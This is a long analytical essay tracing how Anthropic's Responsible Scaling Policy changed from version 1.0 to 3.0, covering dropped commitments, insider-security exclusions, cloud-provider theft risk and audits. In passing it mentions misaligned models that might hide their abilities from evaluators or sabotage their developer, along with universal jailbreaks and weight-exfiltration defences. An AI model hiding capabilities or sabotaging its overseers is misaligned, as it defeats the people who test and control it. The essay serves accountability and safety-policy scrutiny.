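People could reasonably have expected something between these two. Version 1.0 and the reservation Habryka remembers both suggest that Anthropic would change its requirements if it learned something about risk or safeguards, but would not drop the pause merely because it had become expensive or competitors were racing. Version 1.0 is public. The evidence that employees said the same thing in conversation is mostly private testimony, although Thomas's concession supports it.

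Whether version 3.0 met that expectation depends partly on which of Anthropic's explanations one accepts. Karnofsky says the revision was mainly meant to correct design flaws, which is close to the reasons for change the company gave in 2023. Kaplan told *TIME* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". His explanation is much harder to describe as learning, because the footnote in version 1.0 shows that Anthropic already knew its competitors might be less careful.

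### How much people relied on it

Karnofsky had seen few specific cases of reliance, but he had joined Anthropic only about a year earlier, so his experience is weak evidence about 2023 and 2024. The discussion under his post produced some details, but they support a weaker claim than the critics' general one.

Habryka estimated that around 60 per cent of the AI safety field's talent and funding had moved to plans based on conditional commitments. A METR employee who tracks its hiring replied that only two or three of its staff had worked full-time on technical AI safety before joining. Another participant then named fourteen people at METR who had earlier been involved in the field. The METR employee answered that many of them had been students or had worked in grantmaking or policy, so METR had not drawn them away from technical research.

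The two were partly counting different things, and neither count shows that people relied on Anthropic. The fourteen names show that METR attracted people who already cared about AI risk, but nobody in the exchange said that any of them joined because Anthropic had promised to pause. Habryka first said that most safety work at Anthropic was oriented around the policy in 2024 and 2025. After Karnofsky objected, he lowered his estimate of the policy's influence on priorities to something like 15 to 20 per cent of the company's work.

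There is similar disagreement about computer security. Habryka believes that Anthropic's assurances led people to plan as if a company could keep its weights safe from China. A participant who had discussed the highest level of security at length with funders, think tanks and government staff could not remember anyone mentioning Anthropic's policy specifically, though it might have contributed. Habryka explained that he had meant people without a security background, including leaders in the effective altruism movement and AI safety researchers. Both may be describing their own circles accurately, and specialists would have been less likely to take a company's word on a question they could assess themselves.

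The best evidence of reliance is therefore still Thomas's statement about recruitment, because he works for Anthropic and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. It establishes that the policy helped attract some employees, but not how many, or whether any of them would have gone elsewhere if they had expected the company to drop the pause. A message from the time showing what Anthropic had told an employee or investor, and what that person decided because of it, would be much stronger evidence.

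## The 2024 rewrite and the dropped promise to define ASL-4

In October 2024, sixteen months before version 3.0, critics first accused Anthropic of loosening its policy. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* presented version 2.0 as the product of a year's practical experience. The rewrite is hard to call stricter or weaker overall, because Anthropic raised some requirements, lowered others and replaced several with different kinds of requirements.

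| Subject | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "ASL" | Safeguards, and loosely the models that needed them | Safeguards only | Clarified |
| Retesting for better fine-tuning and tools | Every three months | Every six months | Lowered |
| Models that can act autonomously | Passing half of a set of tasks triggers ASL-3 | Reaching a similar level triggers more testing and faster preparation | Lowered |
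| Automated AI research | Mentioned only in early ideas about ASL-4 | A threshold that requires at least ASL-3 security | Raised |
| Evidence that a model is below a threshold | Results of tests specified in advance | A written case that the model is far enough away | Exchanged |
| Margin for error in the tests | A sixfold buffer in effective compute | Informal forecasts | Lowered |
| ASL-3 security | A list of measures | A general standard and a way of showing that the company meets it | Exchanged |
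| ASL-2 security | Includes monitoring for distillation, in which outsiders copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers | No such requirement | Lowered |

Anthropic did not always use the same labels. It announced the last change, for example, under a heading that began with the word "Clarified".

The new meaning of "ASL" was a smaller change than it looked, because Anthropic had already explained in a footnote to version 1.0 that the term referred mainly to safeguards. In practice, though, the new definition let a threshold require only some of a level's safeguards, as the threshold for automated research did. Under the old scheme, a model that reached a level needed all of them.

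The 2024 rewrite did weaken the safeguards required for autonomous models. Version 1.0 listed five sample tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours, such as writing a simple computer worm that spreads to undefended machines. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and a model that passed half the tasks needed ASL-3 safeguards. From version 2.0, such a model could stay under ASL-2, although Anthropic aimed to have ASL-3 security nearly ready by then. Anthropic explained that it had set the original trigger while still working out what the threats were, and no longer thought these abilities required ASL-3. Because it stated both the reduction and the reason openly, critics can only object that the reason was wrong.

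### Two changes the changelog left out

Two other commitments from 2023 had been dropped or weakened by version 2.1, and the changelog's summaries of the main changes mention neither. In version 1.0, Anthropic promised to manage its "plans and finances" so that it could support a pause in training. By version 2.1, it promised only to write procedures for a pause and rehearse them. A company can rehearse a pause it cannot afford, so this lowered the requirement.

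The other change was to the policy's exceptions. In 2023, Anthropic wrote that it could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state's reckless AI development made a global catastrophe imminent and AI would help to prevent it. Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible. The exit clause that replaced this passage could apply to any rival whose carelessness posed a serious risk to the world, and did not require Anthropic to consult a government first.

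This matters for Karnofsky's claim that Anthropic had always warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. That broader warning came later. The 2023 policy warned about rogue states and imminent catastrophe, and readers at the time could hardly have taken this to cover ordinary competition between companies.

### From a list of security measures to a standard

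Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, compared the old and new security requirements in the discussion of his post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. In version 1.0, Anthropic had committed to specific protections for ASL-3: keeping a strict inventory of its software, sweeping its premises for intruders, requiring more than one person to approve sensitive actions, setting traps for attackers, and limiting how many queries each set of credentials could make. It had also promised to publish a fuller list after RAND released its report on protecting model weights. The report came out in May 2024, but Stein-Perlman found that Anthropic had never published the list.

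Version 2.0 instead required Anthropic to be "highly protected" against most attackers, and to show this through analysis of the threats, recognised security frameworks and plans for audits. Stein-Perlman thought this standard was too vague and very far from passing the LeCun test, named after Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic of catastrophic AI risk. A policy passes if it would still work when carried out by someone who thinks the danger is nonsense. He also noticed that Anthropic expected ASL-3 to occupy 5 to 10 per cent of its staff, though it had said in May that about 8 per cent already worked on security or related matters.

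Another participant agreed that Anthropic had dropped various specifics but found the new text less vague on the most important points, because it specified which attackers the company had to withstand and how the company would check its defences. Stein-Perlman then changed his mind. He wrote that nobody yet knew which protections would matter most, so a company that committed to particular ones would waste resources. He now preferred commitments about the process, though he thought strong commitments of this kind would need outside auditors.

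Many of the old measures still appeared outside the policy, on Anthropic's web page for updates to it. The page described Anthropic's plans for ASL-3 security, which included a software inventory, sweeps for intruders, approval by several people and traps baited with fake model weights. But Anthropic called these descriptions "non-binding", so it could drop any of the measures without amending the policy, provided it still met the general standard.

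The exchange also concealed a weaker security standard. Version 1.0 required ASL-3 security to make theft significantly expensive for advanced attackers such as states. Version 2.0 excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, on the grounds that further testing should confirm that the model would not help them much. This reasoning is sensible if the concern is that a state might use the model to build weapons it could build anyway, but it is less reassuring if the state might pass the model on or use it to develop more powerful AI.

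SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, took a harsher view of the rewrite and cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9. It objected mainly that Anthropic had replaced precise thresholds and safeguards with qualitative descriptions. The company still described the abilities it wanted to detect and what its protections should achieve, but gave few details of the tests or the protections. SaferAI thought Anthropic was asking the public to accept a "trust us to handle it appropriately" approach.

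Stein-Perlman's revised view and SaferAI's criticism are compatible. A general standard may improve security by letting engineers choose the most useful protections, but it may also make it harder for outsiders to tell whether the company has met it. Outside auditors could have provided some of the missing scrutiny, but version 2.0 required only plans for audits whose findings would go to management.

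### The requirements Anthropic missed

When it published version 2.0, Anthropic also disclosed four ways in which it had fallen short of the full letter of version 1.0:

- It finished its most recent tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the sample autonomy tasks without amending the policy, which on one reading it had to do.
- Some of its tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as asking it to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.
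- In one area of risk, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer.

Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had created more than minimal risk. It concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and that the company had to track its compliance better.

It is only partly fair to accuse Anthropic of moving the goalposts by missing its testing deadline and then extending it. A three-day delay hardly justifies doubling the interval, since a short grace period would have been enough. But Anthropic also said that testing every three months had forced staff to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones. It still required new tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute, so large advances would not have to wait six months. The change did lower the requirement, because improvements in fine-tuning and tools could now go untested for twice as long. Whether it was worthwhile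 depends on how much better the tests became.

The new autonomy tasks are a clearer case of learning. In 2023, Anthropic called the original tasks placeholders and said they would almost certainly change substantially. Nobody should have wanted Anthropic to keep using tests it thought were worse, and if it broke a rule by replacing them, it was the rule about updating the document.

Anthropic responded to the missing techniques mainly by promising to change its conduct. It began to track such gaps, and version 2.0 still required it to get as much out of a model as a realistic attacker could. But Anthropic dropped a more specific rule, which counted a model as dangerous if further work could make it so for less than 1 per cent of the cost of training it. The requirement to match an attacker may be stricter or looser than that rule, depending on which attacker the testers have in mind.

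The change to the buffer is the hardest to defend. Anthropic had meant its tests to trigger well before a model became dangerous. If a model would be dangerous at 60 units of effective compute, for example, a sixfold buffer means the test should trigger at 10. A model just below 10 would pass, but Anthropic would test it again after a fourfold increase, at just under 40, and the test would trigger before the model reached 60. Without a test designed to trigger that early, Anthropic could not know whether it would get a warning in time.

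Anthropic said it could not confidently predict the size of the buffer with its methods, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It thought this was acceptable while models improved fairly smoothly, but conceded that it might need numerical predictions later. Anthropic was right to be honest about this uncertainty, but testers who don't know how much margin they have should have a reason to test more often or act on weaker signs of danger. Anthropic made its regular tests less frequent, though it partly compensated with the new burden-of-proof rule. That rule later led it to activate ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, which is good evidence that the new approach could be demanding in practice.

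The timing also counts in Anthropic's favour, because in October 2024 it still classed all its models as needing only ASL-2 safeguards. It was therefore not relaxing these rules to release a model it had already found to be dangerous. Outsiders knew about the lapses because the company had reported them.

Still, the disclosure supports SaferAI's point about precision. Anthropic could report the three-day delay and the missing buffer because the old rule set a deadline and a numerical requirement. It is much harder to show that a company has failed to make "a compelling case", so fewer reported lapses after 2024 would be weak evidence of better compliance.

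### The promise to define ASL-4

Version 1.0 defined only the first three safety levels. Anthropic compared writing the rest to building an aeroplane while flying it. It promised to define ASL-4 "by the time we reach ASL-3", ASL-5 before it reached ASL-4, and so on, so that it would always have rules for its next model.

Elsewhere in the document, Anthropic said more specifically that before training a model past the point where it triggered the ASL-3 tests, it would describe the dangerous abilities that belonged to ASL-4 and develop tests for early signs of them. If those signs appeared before the corresponding safeguards were ready, it would have to pause. Anthropic expected the tests to be difficult to design, partly because a misaligned model at that level might be able to hide its abilities.

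It is less clear whether Anthropic also had to write the ASL-4 safeguards by then. The general promise to "define ASL-4" suggests that it did, but the detailed versions mention only abilities and tests. On the narrower reading, the company could wait to write the safeguards until a model came close to needing them.

In version 2.0, Anthropic wrote that it was still working on the thresholds that would require ASL-4 safeguards. In version 2.1, on 31 March 2025, it gave up its original promise to define the next level's evaluations in advance. According to the changelog, it had "decided not to maintain" this commitment because dangerous abilities do not naturally come in discrete levels. Anthropic promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. It would add any threshold for which the new safeguards would be insufficient, and check that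 the model was far enough below it.

The reason is a good argument against grouping the tests by level, because models might become very good at automating research long before they could help a state design new weapons. But Anthropic could have accepted that argument and still promised to publish the early-warning tests for each higher threshold before it needed them.

By the time Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025, Anthropic had done part of what it had promised in 2023. It had defined CBRN-4 as the ability to raise a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class state weapons programme. It had also defined AI R&D-5 as two years' progress in one. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold in an average year, so this meant growth of roughly 1,000-fold (35 × 35, rounded down). But it had not written the ASL-4 safeguards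 or put the warning-sign tests into the policy.

Garrison Lovely reported the change in Obsolete on the day of the launch, accusing Anthropic in the headline of "quietly backpedalling". He had asked how the company could treat Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model without having publicly defined ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and referred him to the October 2024 revision. This answer was at best incomplete, since Anthropic did not record its decision to drop the promise until March 2025. After publication, the company told Lovely that the current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. He added this to the article, but replied that the original promise had also covered the warning-sign evaluations.

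Both were right about the text. Anthropic had also announced that it had ruled out the need for ASL-4 safeguards for Opus 4, so it had evidently assessed the model against the higher thresholds, which was much of the purpose of the original promise. But the policy did not specify which test results would have led to the opposite conclusion. A company that sets and publishes those criteria in advance has a harder time explaining away an unwelcome result.

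Lovely also corrected his account of how Anthropic disclosed the change. He had looked at the main version history, which did not mention the lost commitment, but he acknowledges in the updated article that a redline linked from the same page discussed it. A reader then pointed out that Anthropic had replaced the promise with another one and had said so in the changelog at the end of version 2.1. The change was therefore not secret, since Anthropic had disclosed it more than seven weeks before Lovely's report. "Quietly" is a fairer description, because Anthropic called version 2.1 a set of minor updates on its web page, and a reader had to reach the last paragraph of an eighteen-page document to learn what the company had given up.

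Anthropic therefore kept the part of the promise about defining dangerous abilities, but replaced the part about tests with a weaker commitment. The old promise required it to produce the tests, while the new one lets it reconsider a list of thresholds and change nothing. It made this change less than eight weeks before it first activated ASL-3, which was the deadline for the tests. That timing counts against the company more than anything about version 2.0 does. However, the update that made this change also added the two higher thresholds, which a company trying only to escape scrutiny would have had little reason to add.

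## The security change eight days before ASL-3 took effect

Six weeks after dropping its promise about ASL-4 tests, Anthropic weakened a requirement of ASL-3. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, reduced the number of employees whom the ASL-3 Security Standard had to stop from stealing model weights. On 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. The next day Greenblatt objected, first on Twitter and then on LessWrong, that a company shouldn't weaken a requirement at the last minute to meet it.

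No earlier revision had weakened a rule so soon before the rule took effect. The timing looks bad, but Anthropic published the change with its reasons, and it is not obvious how much protection the company gave up.

### The old footnote and the new one

Version 2.2 changed a footnote to the standard's list of attackers Anthropic had to withstand. The list itself, in the main text, still included internal employees. According to the changelog, the policy had previously made an explicit exception only for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled engineer working for a foreign intelligence service.

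In the new footnote, Anthropic divided insiders into two groups. "Sophisticated" insiders have permanent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access, while "basic" insiders have no access. Anthropic promised robust controls only against basic insiders who were not working for a state.

| Insider | Before 14 May 2025 | From 14 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Has no access to systems that process weights, and acts alone | Covered | Covered |
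| Has access to those systems or can request it, and acts alone | Covered, on the plain reading | Excluded |
| Works for a state, but is not highly sophisticated | Not explicitly excluded | Excluded |
| Works for a state, and is highly sophisticated | Excluded | Excluded |

The exclusion of state-compromised insiders changed little, because the main text already excluded state programmes that target Anthropic by compromising its staff. The exclusion of people with access matters much more. A "sophisticated" insider needs no particular skill, so the exclusion covers a novice who can request access, while an expert hacker who can't request it counts as a basic insider.

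### Why the size of the change is unclear

Anthropic called the change a minor revision. Greenblatt was unsure, because the company had not published the share of its staff who could get this access or explained what counted as a system that processes weights. He guessed that the phrase covered any way of working on the weights except through a trusted, restricted interface. If so, the exclusion could apply to much of the technical staff.

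Suppose Anthropic had 1,000 employees. If 5 per cent of them could get access, the new footnote excluded 50 people, whom the company could watch closely even without promising to. If 60 per cent could, it excluded 600, and the promise covered only the 400 least able to steal anything. In the changelog, Anthropic referred to a "relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft", which suggests a share closer to 5 per cent than 60. But it gave no number, and some people with access may be unable to use it for theft.

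Even if the change excluded only 5 per cent of employees, those employees pose most of the insider risk. The size of the excluded group mainly affects how many people Anthropic has to trust and how many accounts an outside thief could use.

Greenblatt also pointed out that organised criminals often break into a company by taking over an employee's account and using that person's access. In the example above, if 5 per cent of staff had access, a gang that took over ten accounts at random would have about a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one with access. If 60 per cent had it, the gang would be almost certain to succeed. Real criminals would target employees with access, so they would do better than chance in both cases. Greenblatt therefore doubted that Anthropic could be highly protected against organised crime, as the standard still required, without meeting the original requirement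 for insiders.

Hacked accounts and dishonest employees are overlapping but different problems. A criminal with a stolen password may lack the employee's physical security key and may not know what to say when a colleague asks why he needs the weights, whereas a dishonest employee has the key and can invent a convincing reason. So Anthropic could have good defences against hacked accounts and poor ones against its own researchers. Greenblatt's argument still gives reason to doubt that the company could drop its protections against employees without affecting its defences against hacked accounts.

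He also thought the change made oversight within the company harder. An employee who understands security can test the company's security by asking how easily she could steal the weights herself. Once the standard no longer requires Anthropic to stop her, finding that she could do it easily doesn't show that Anthropic is breaking its policy. She would have to estimate how well the company could resist a criminal gang, which is harder to judge and to explain to colleagues.

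Someone in the discussion asked why a company that spends so much on safety research would resist better security. One person replied that strict protection might require a randomly chosen colleague to inspect all the code and commands whenever a researcher wanted to do anything unusual with the weights, and might require offices and data centres to have no internet connection. These measures could slow research considerably, so Anthropic had a practical reason to want a narrower rule, although its published explanation was about risk rather than the burden on research.

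### Did the risks depend on stolen weights?

Two thresholds required ASL-3 security, and Anthropic argued that protection against these insiders mattered little for either. For CBRN-3, it worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's protections, was more likely than theft to cause this. For AI R&D-4, it worried mostly about a model sabotaging the company from within, which could happen without any theft.

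The argument about CBRN-3 is reasonable but incomplete. A jailbreak posted online could reach thousands of people within hours, whereas an employee who stole the weights would need expensive computers to run them and would probably not share them with amateur terrorists. Greenblatt was somewhat sympathetic to this argument, but replied that other people might steal a valuable model for reasons unrelated to weapons, and that the weights could then spread widely. The stolen copy would also become more dangerous as techniques for getting the most out of a model improved.

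Anthropic took theft more seriously in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which it published alongside Claude Opus 4. There the company explained that a thief could run the model on other computers, out of reach of its monitoring. The thief would then have the long, unrestricted access that Anthropic considered central to the danger from biological weapons. This is consistent with the changelog, since theft can be serious and still less likely than a jailbreak. But Anthropic's case then depends on how likely insider theft is, and the company published no estimate.

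The reasoning about AI R&D-4 is weaker. At that threshold, Anthropic required only ASL-3 security and a written case about misaligned models. If the danger did not generally depend on stolen weights, it is hard to see why the company had chosen a standard against theft. The argument would justify dropping the whole security requirement at that threshold, not just the part about insiders.

Greenblatt thought theft did matter there. A model that could do a junior researcher's whole job would also be fast, cheap, and better than people at some narrow tasks. He guessed it would speed up AI research by about half, so a year's work would take eight months. He thought *AI 2027*, a forecast scenario, implied roughly a doubling in speed. A careless or hostile developer that stole such a model could use it to catch up.

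Greenblatt's strongest objection was about how long ASL-3 security would have to last. Anthropic had judged the risk at the point where a model first reaches a threshold, but the same security had to be enough until a model reached the next one. For automated research, the next threshold was AI R&D-5, where AI makes two years of ordinary progress in one. He thought Anthropic might not require stronger security until AI was making research something like five times as fast, and that it might be late to notice the speedup.

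The policy's own figures suggest a lower number, though still a high one. Anthropic's estimate of 35-fold yearly growth in effective compute was the product of 4.2-fold growth in raw computing power and about 8.4-fold growth from better methods. Two years of growth in a single year would be about 1,225-fold. If computing power still grew only 4.2-fold, better methods would have to contribute a factor of about 290, which would normally take 2.7 years. On this calculation, ASL-3 security would have to protect models that made research on methods up to 2.7 times as fast. Greenblatt thought AI R&D-4 should already trigger ASL-4 security.

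Anthropic could have answered that it had promised to add any missing thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. But Greenblatt noted that it had not defined a lower research threshold that required ASL-4 security.

This gap did not affect any model before the rules changed again. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, although it said that this was increasingly difficult to establish and that it had to rely on more subjective judgements than it liked. Version 3.0 replaced the whole scheme two weeks later. The case for the change therefore depends mainly on CBRN-3, where Anthropic's reasoning was better.

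That doesn't explain the timing. Anthropic mentioned no new evidence about theft or jailbreaks in the changelog, and it could have made the same argument about CBRN-3 in October 2024. A participant in the discussion expected more cases like this, and thought that people inside the company would see them as necessary updates that were obvious only in hindsight. This is plausible, because people often read a rule closely only when they are about to apply it, but updates like these are also how a company would gradually lower its standards without anyone deciding to.

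### The protections Anthropic activated

Anthropic had been preparing for ASL-3 for some time. After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model before Opus 4, it decided to apply ASL-3 protections to its next most advanced model even if it had not established that they were necessary. It wanted to be ready early and to learn from running them.

For deployment, Anthropic relied mainly on its jailbreak classifiers, which at first covered only biological weapons. It also paid outsiders to report universal jailbreaks, looked for new ones on public forums and black markets, and planned to reinforce the classifiers within days or weeks of finding one. It acknowledged that this first version would almost certainly have flaws.

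For security, it introduced more than 100 new controls. Two of them are particularly relevant to insiders:

- **Two-party authorisation.** An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically after a limited time.
- **Egress bandwidth controls.** These are the limits on outgoing data that Karnofsky later called a reasonable bet.

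Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte. At one gigabyte per second, a thief could copy them in about 17 minutes. Limiting the speed to ten megabytes per second would stretch that to nearly 28 hours, giving the security team much longer to notice. Even an employee with legitimate access would have to get around the limit. In May 2025, however, Anthropic described these controls as preliminary and expected to lower the limits "over time" until undetected theft became very difficult.

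Both measures offer some protection against the people Anthropic had just excluded. In October 2024, the company had planned to replace staff's permanent high-level access to the weights with temporary access on request. An employee under that system is a sophisticated insider by the new definition. Anthropic was therefore building defences against these employees while no longer promising that the defences would be sufficient.

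Nothing suggests that Anthropic switched off a protection on 14 May, and in its launch announcement it promised to keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders. The change lowered the level of security that others could hold Anthropic to. It therefore matters more for deciding whether to rely on the policy than for judging the risk of theft in May 2025, which depended more on the actual controls.

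The report contains a few signs that Anthropic only narrowly met even the new standard. The company had 5.2 per cent of its employees working on security or related matters, just above the minimum it had expected to need. It had reported about 8 per cent a year earlier, though it may have counted differently or hired faster in other areas. It also listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next tasks, so some gaps remained on the day ASL-3 took effect. Anthropic named sophisticated insiders among the attackers outside the standard, but didn't mention there that it had excluded them eight days earlier.

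### Had Anthropic already broken the old rule?

Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic had been out of compliance before it changed the footnote. Once the company could not rule out that a model had reached CBRN-3, it had to apply ASL-3 security immediately or use equally good temporary measures. He asked why Anthropic had changed the standard if its security already met the old one.

Greenblatt acknowledged innocent explanations. Anthropic might have met the old standard with measures that were too expensive to keep up, or deleted any copies of the weights outside secure storage until the new footnote took effect. A late security assessment might have found a weakness that Anthropic then covered with temporary measures. Or Anthropic might have decided what the model was capable of only after 14 May, in which case the old standard never applied to Opus 4. Greenblatt hoped this last explanation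 was wrong, because it would mean Anthropic had decided no more than eight days before release. He thought it would be especially bad if Anthropic had delayed the tests until the standard was weaker.

Karnofsky said in 2026 that staff had disagreed over whether ASL-3 security had to stop technically skilled insiders. So another possible explanation is that Anthropic thought the old footnote never required this protection, and changed it to settle the argument.

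| What may have happened | Did Anthropic break the old rule? | What evidence would support it |
|---|---|---|
| It could not rule out CBRN-3 before 14 May, and its security met only the new standard | Yes | An earlier decision about the model, with no adequate temporary measures |
| It could not rule out CBRN-3 before 14 May, but temporary measures met the old standard | No | The plan for those measures, which it had to share with the board and the LTBT |
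| It reached its decision on or after 14 May | Not by the letter | A dated decision, and a good reason for the timing of the tests |
| It had always read the old footnote as excluding these employees | Not on its own reading | A written interpretation from before the change |

Anthropic's public statements don't establish when the old rule began to require anything. In its announcement, Anthropic presented ASL-3 as a voluntary precaution and noted that the policy allowed it to use a higher standard than it was sure a model needed. If ASL-3 was voluntary, the old rule might not have required anything yet. But in the longer report, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4's test results meant it "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3, which under the policy was enough to make the standard mandatory. Neither document gives the date Anthropic reached this conclusion.

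Anthropic should be able to answer the question from its records. Its leaders had to base their decision on a Capability Report, ideally within about a month of the model becoming notably more capable. The company had also promised to notify a US government body if a model needed more than ASL-2 protection. The dates of the report and the notice would help rule out some of the explanations, even if Anthropic kept their contents secret.

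The changelog fits the fourth explanation, that Anthropic was only clarifying its meaning, only loosely. Anthropic wrote that it had "explicitly" excluded just one kind of insider before, so it may have excluded others implicitly. But it then presented the new footnote as an exclusion and defended it on the grounds that the risks did not warrant more security. If it had only been clarifying its meaning, it could have given a simpler explanation.

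Karnofsky thinks the stricter goal was unrealistic in the time available, which makes it more likely that Anthropic could not meet it. He also thinks the weaker reading did not require bandwidth controls, so the large effort that went into them suggests that at least some people were aiming for more than that reading required. The most natural explanation is that Anthropic approached the deadline with security that satisfied only the weaker reading of its rule, and then wrote that reading into the policy. Anthropic may not have broken the old rule, though, because temporary measures could have covered the gap for a few weeks, especially before release, when fewer systems needed a copy of the weights.

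Greenblatt did not think the immediate danger was great. He guessed that the models of the time would cause around 50,000 expected deaths a year if they had no safeguards, and he thought a temporary period of weaker security for Opus 4 was not a very big deal. He acknowledged that Anthropic had published and explained the change, and thought other companies mostly did worse. He was mainly concerned that outsiders could not tell whether the company had kept its rules, which he thought would matter far more once models could threaten human survival.

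### The argument over cloud providers

The meaning of the new footnote came up again in November 2025, when Habryka argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that Anthropic was probably breaking even the weakened standard. The standard still covered corporate espionage teams. Claude ran in Amazon and Google data centres, and Microsoft's had just been added. Habryka argued that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, its staff would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines holding the weights. He thought a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty.

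He did not think a theft was likely. He put the chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6 per cent, and he didn't regard Anthropic's choice as especially reckless. He objected that the company had promised to be protected against such a team and probably wasn't.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions. When Habryka asked whether this held even if an executive supported the theft, Clinton replied in a brief email that the May update, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern. Karnofsky agreed that the update put this threat outside the policy.

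Habryka was surprised, because he had taken "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic. He had asked between five and fifteen people, many with some background in security, and concluded that Karnofsky's reading was unusual. He estimated that this reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, when he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky cited a US government agency's definition that he thought supported him. He also doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights, and expected that most of the excluded people worked at Anthropic.

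Karnofsky then explained that he had taken "sophisticated insider" to mean someone with authorised access to the weights themselves. The footnote refers to access to systems that process weights, which could include far more people. Karnofsky was one of the company's main advisers on the policy, but six months after the change he wrote that he had asked around and still wasn't sure why Anthropic had worded the footnote that way. The definition determined how much protection Anthropic had given up, and he said he would push for the next version to clarify or revise it.

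On his narrower reading, Anthropic had weakened the standard less than Greenblatt feared. But Anthropic would then still have to protect against data-centre staff without authorised access, and Habryka's original objection would apply to them. Karnofsky's impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them too. He added that the decision wasn't his and that he didn't know all the details of how the company had checked its partners' security.

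Another commenter argued that physical access is less useful than Habryka supposed. Amazon designed its cloud hardware so that none of its staff can read customers' data, and an outside security firm, NCC Group, had examined the design and found no gaps that would undermine that claim. Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success. He also cited Anthropic's paper on what data centres would need to resist such attacks, taking it as a sign that they were not yet secure enough. Neither side could prove its case without inspecting the machines.

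### Whether an auditor has looked

Before activating ASL-3, Anthropic had outside auditors examine an early design of its controls. It reported that they suggested important improvements, but it did not publish their findings. It also held several recognised security certifications, which show that a company follows general good practice but do not establish that it could stop a particular employee from copying the weights.

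Anthropic had promised more than this in its policy. It had said it would commission a roughly yearly outside review of whether it had followed the policy's main procedures, and would occasionally disclose information about reported breaches, as it did in October 2024. As of 1 July 2026, its page of policy updates listed no outside review and no finding on whether the company's security had met the old standard before 14 May 2025. Anthropic may have commissioned a review and kept it private, or found nothing to report.

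The promised review would have covered only procedure, not how good the security was. It could still have checked when Anthropic decided that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 and what protected the weights on that day.

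## What version 3 removed and what it added

When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it kept its promise of a roughly yearly outside review of procedure but replaced most of the rules a reviewer would have checked. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the company's own plans, which it expects to carry out regardless of what its rivals do, from its recommendations to the whole industry. Anthropic turned several of its old requirements into recommendations and dropped others.

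| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready for a dangerous model | Restrict deployment and further training | Delay only in two scenarios that depend on competitors | Mostly removed |
| Security against leading states | ASL-4, expected at the higher thresholds | Roughly SL4, as a recommendation to the industry | Demoted |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Meet a standard of protection | Maintain or improve the existing measures | Kept, but reworded |
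| Models that can do a junior researcher's job | ASL-3 security and a written case about misalignment | No threshold at this level | Removed |
| Preparing for a pause | Write procedures and rehearse them | No such promise | Removed |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Part of the CBRN thresholds | Not covered | Removed |
| Regular assessment | New tests after a fourfold gain in effective compute or six months of other improvements | A Risk Report every three to six months | Exchanged |
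| Sabotage by AI models | Part of the written case about misalignment | A risk category of its own | Added |
| Public safety goals | None required | The Frontier Safety Roadmap | Added |
| Outside review of the risk analysis | Expert input | A full published review, in some cases | Added |

### The safeguards that stayed

In their GovAI analysis, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. That is true of the measures, but Anthropic's promise about them has changed. The ASL-3 Security Standard required Anthropic to be highly protected against a list of attackers. Version 3.0 requires it to keep its measures at least as robust as they were, and Anthropic only expects them to be sufficient. For models that could help amateurs make known weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry take precautions against "opportunistic theft" of the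 weights, a lower standard than the old one. Habryka's complaint that Anthropic was not protected against a determined team of corporate spies would be harder to make under the new text.

Williams and Freund also note that Anthropic removed the sentence committing it not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. This makes it unclear whether the company would pause even if it could not maintain its ASL-3 protections.

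Version 3 removed the threshold for doing a junior researcher's whole job just as Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that its models had reached it. The duty to make a written case about misalignment was removed too, though Anthropic continued part of that work. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it did so for Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the company had generally represented its evidence clearly. But the old policy required Anthropic to mitigate the risk, while under version 3 it can conclude in a Risk Report that the risk is high and still defend going ahead.

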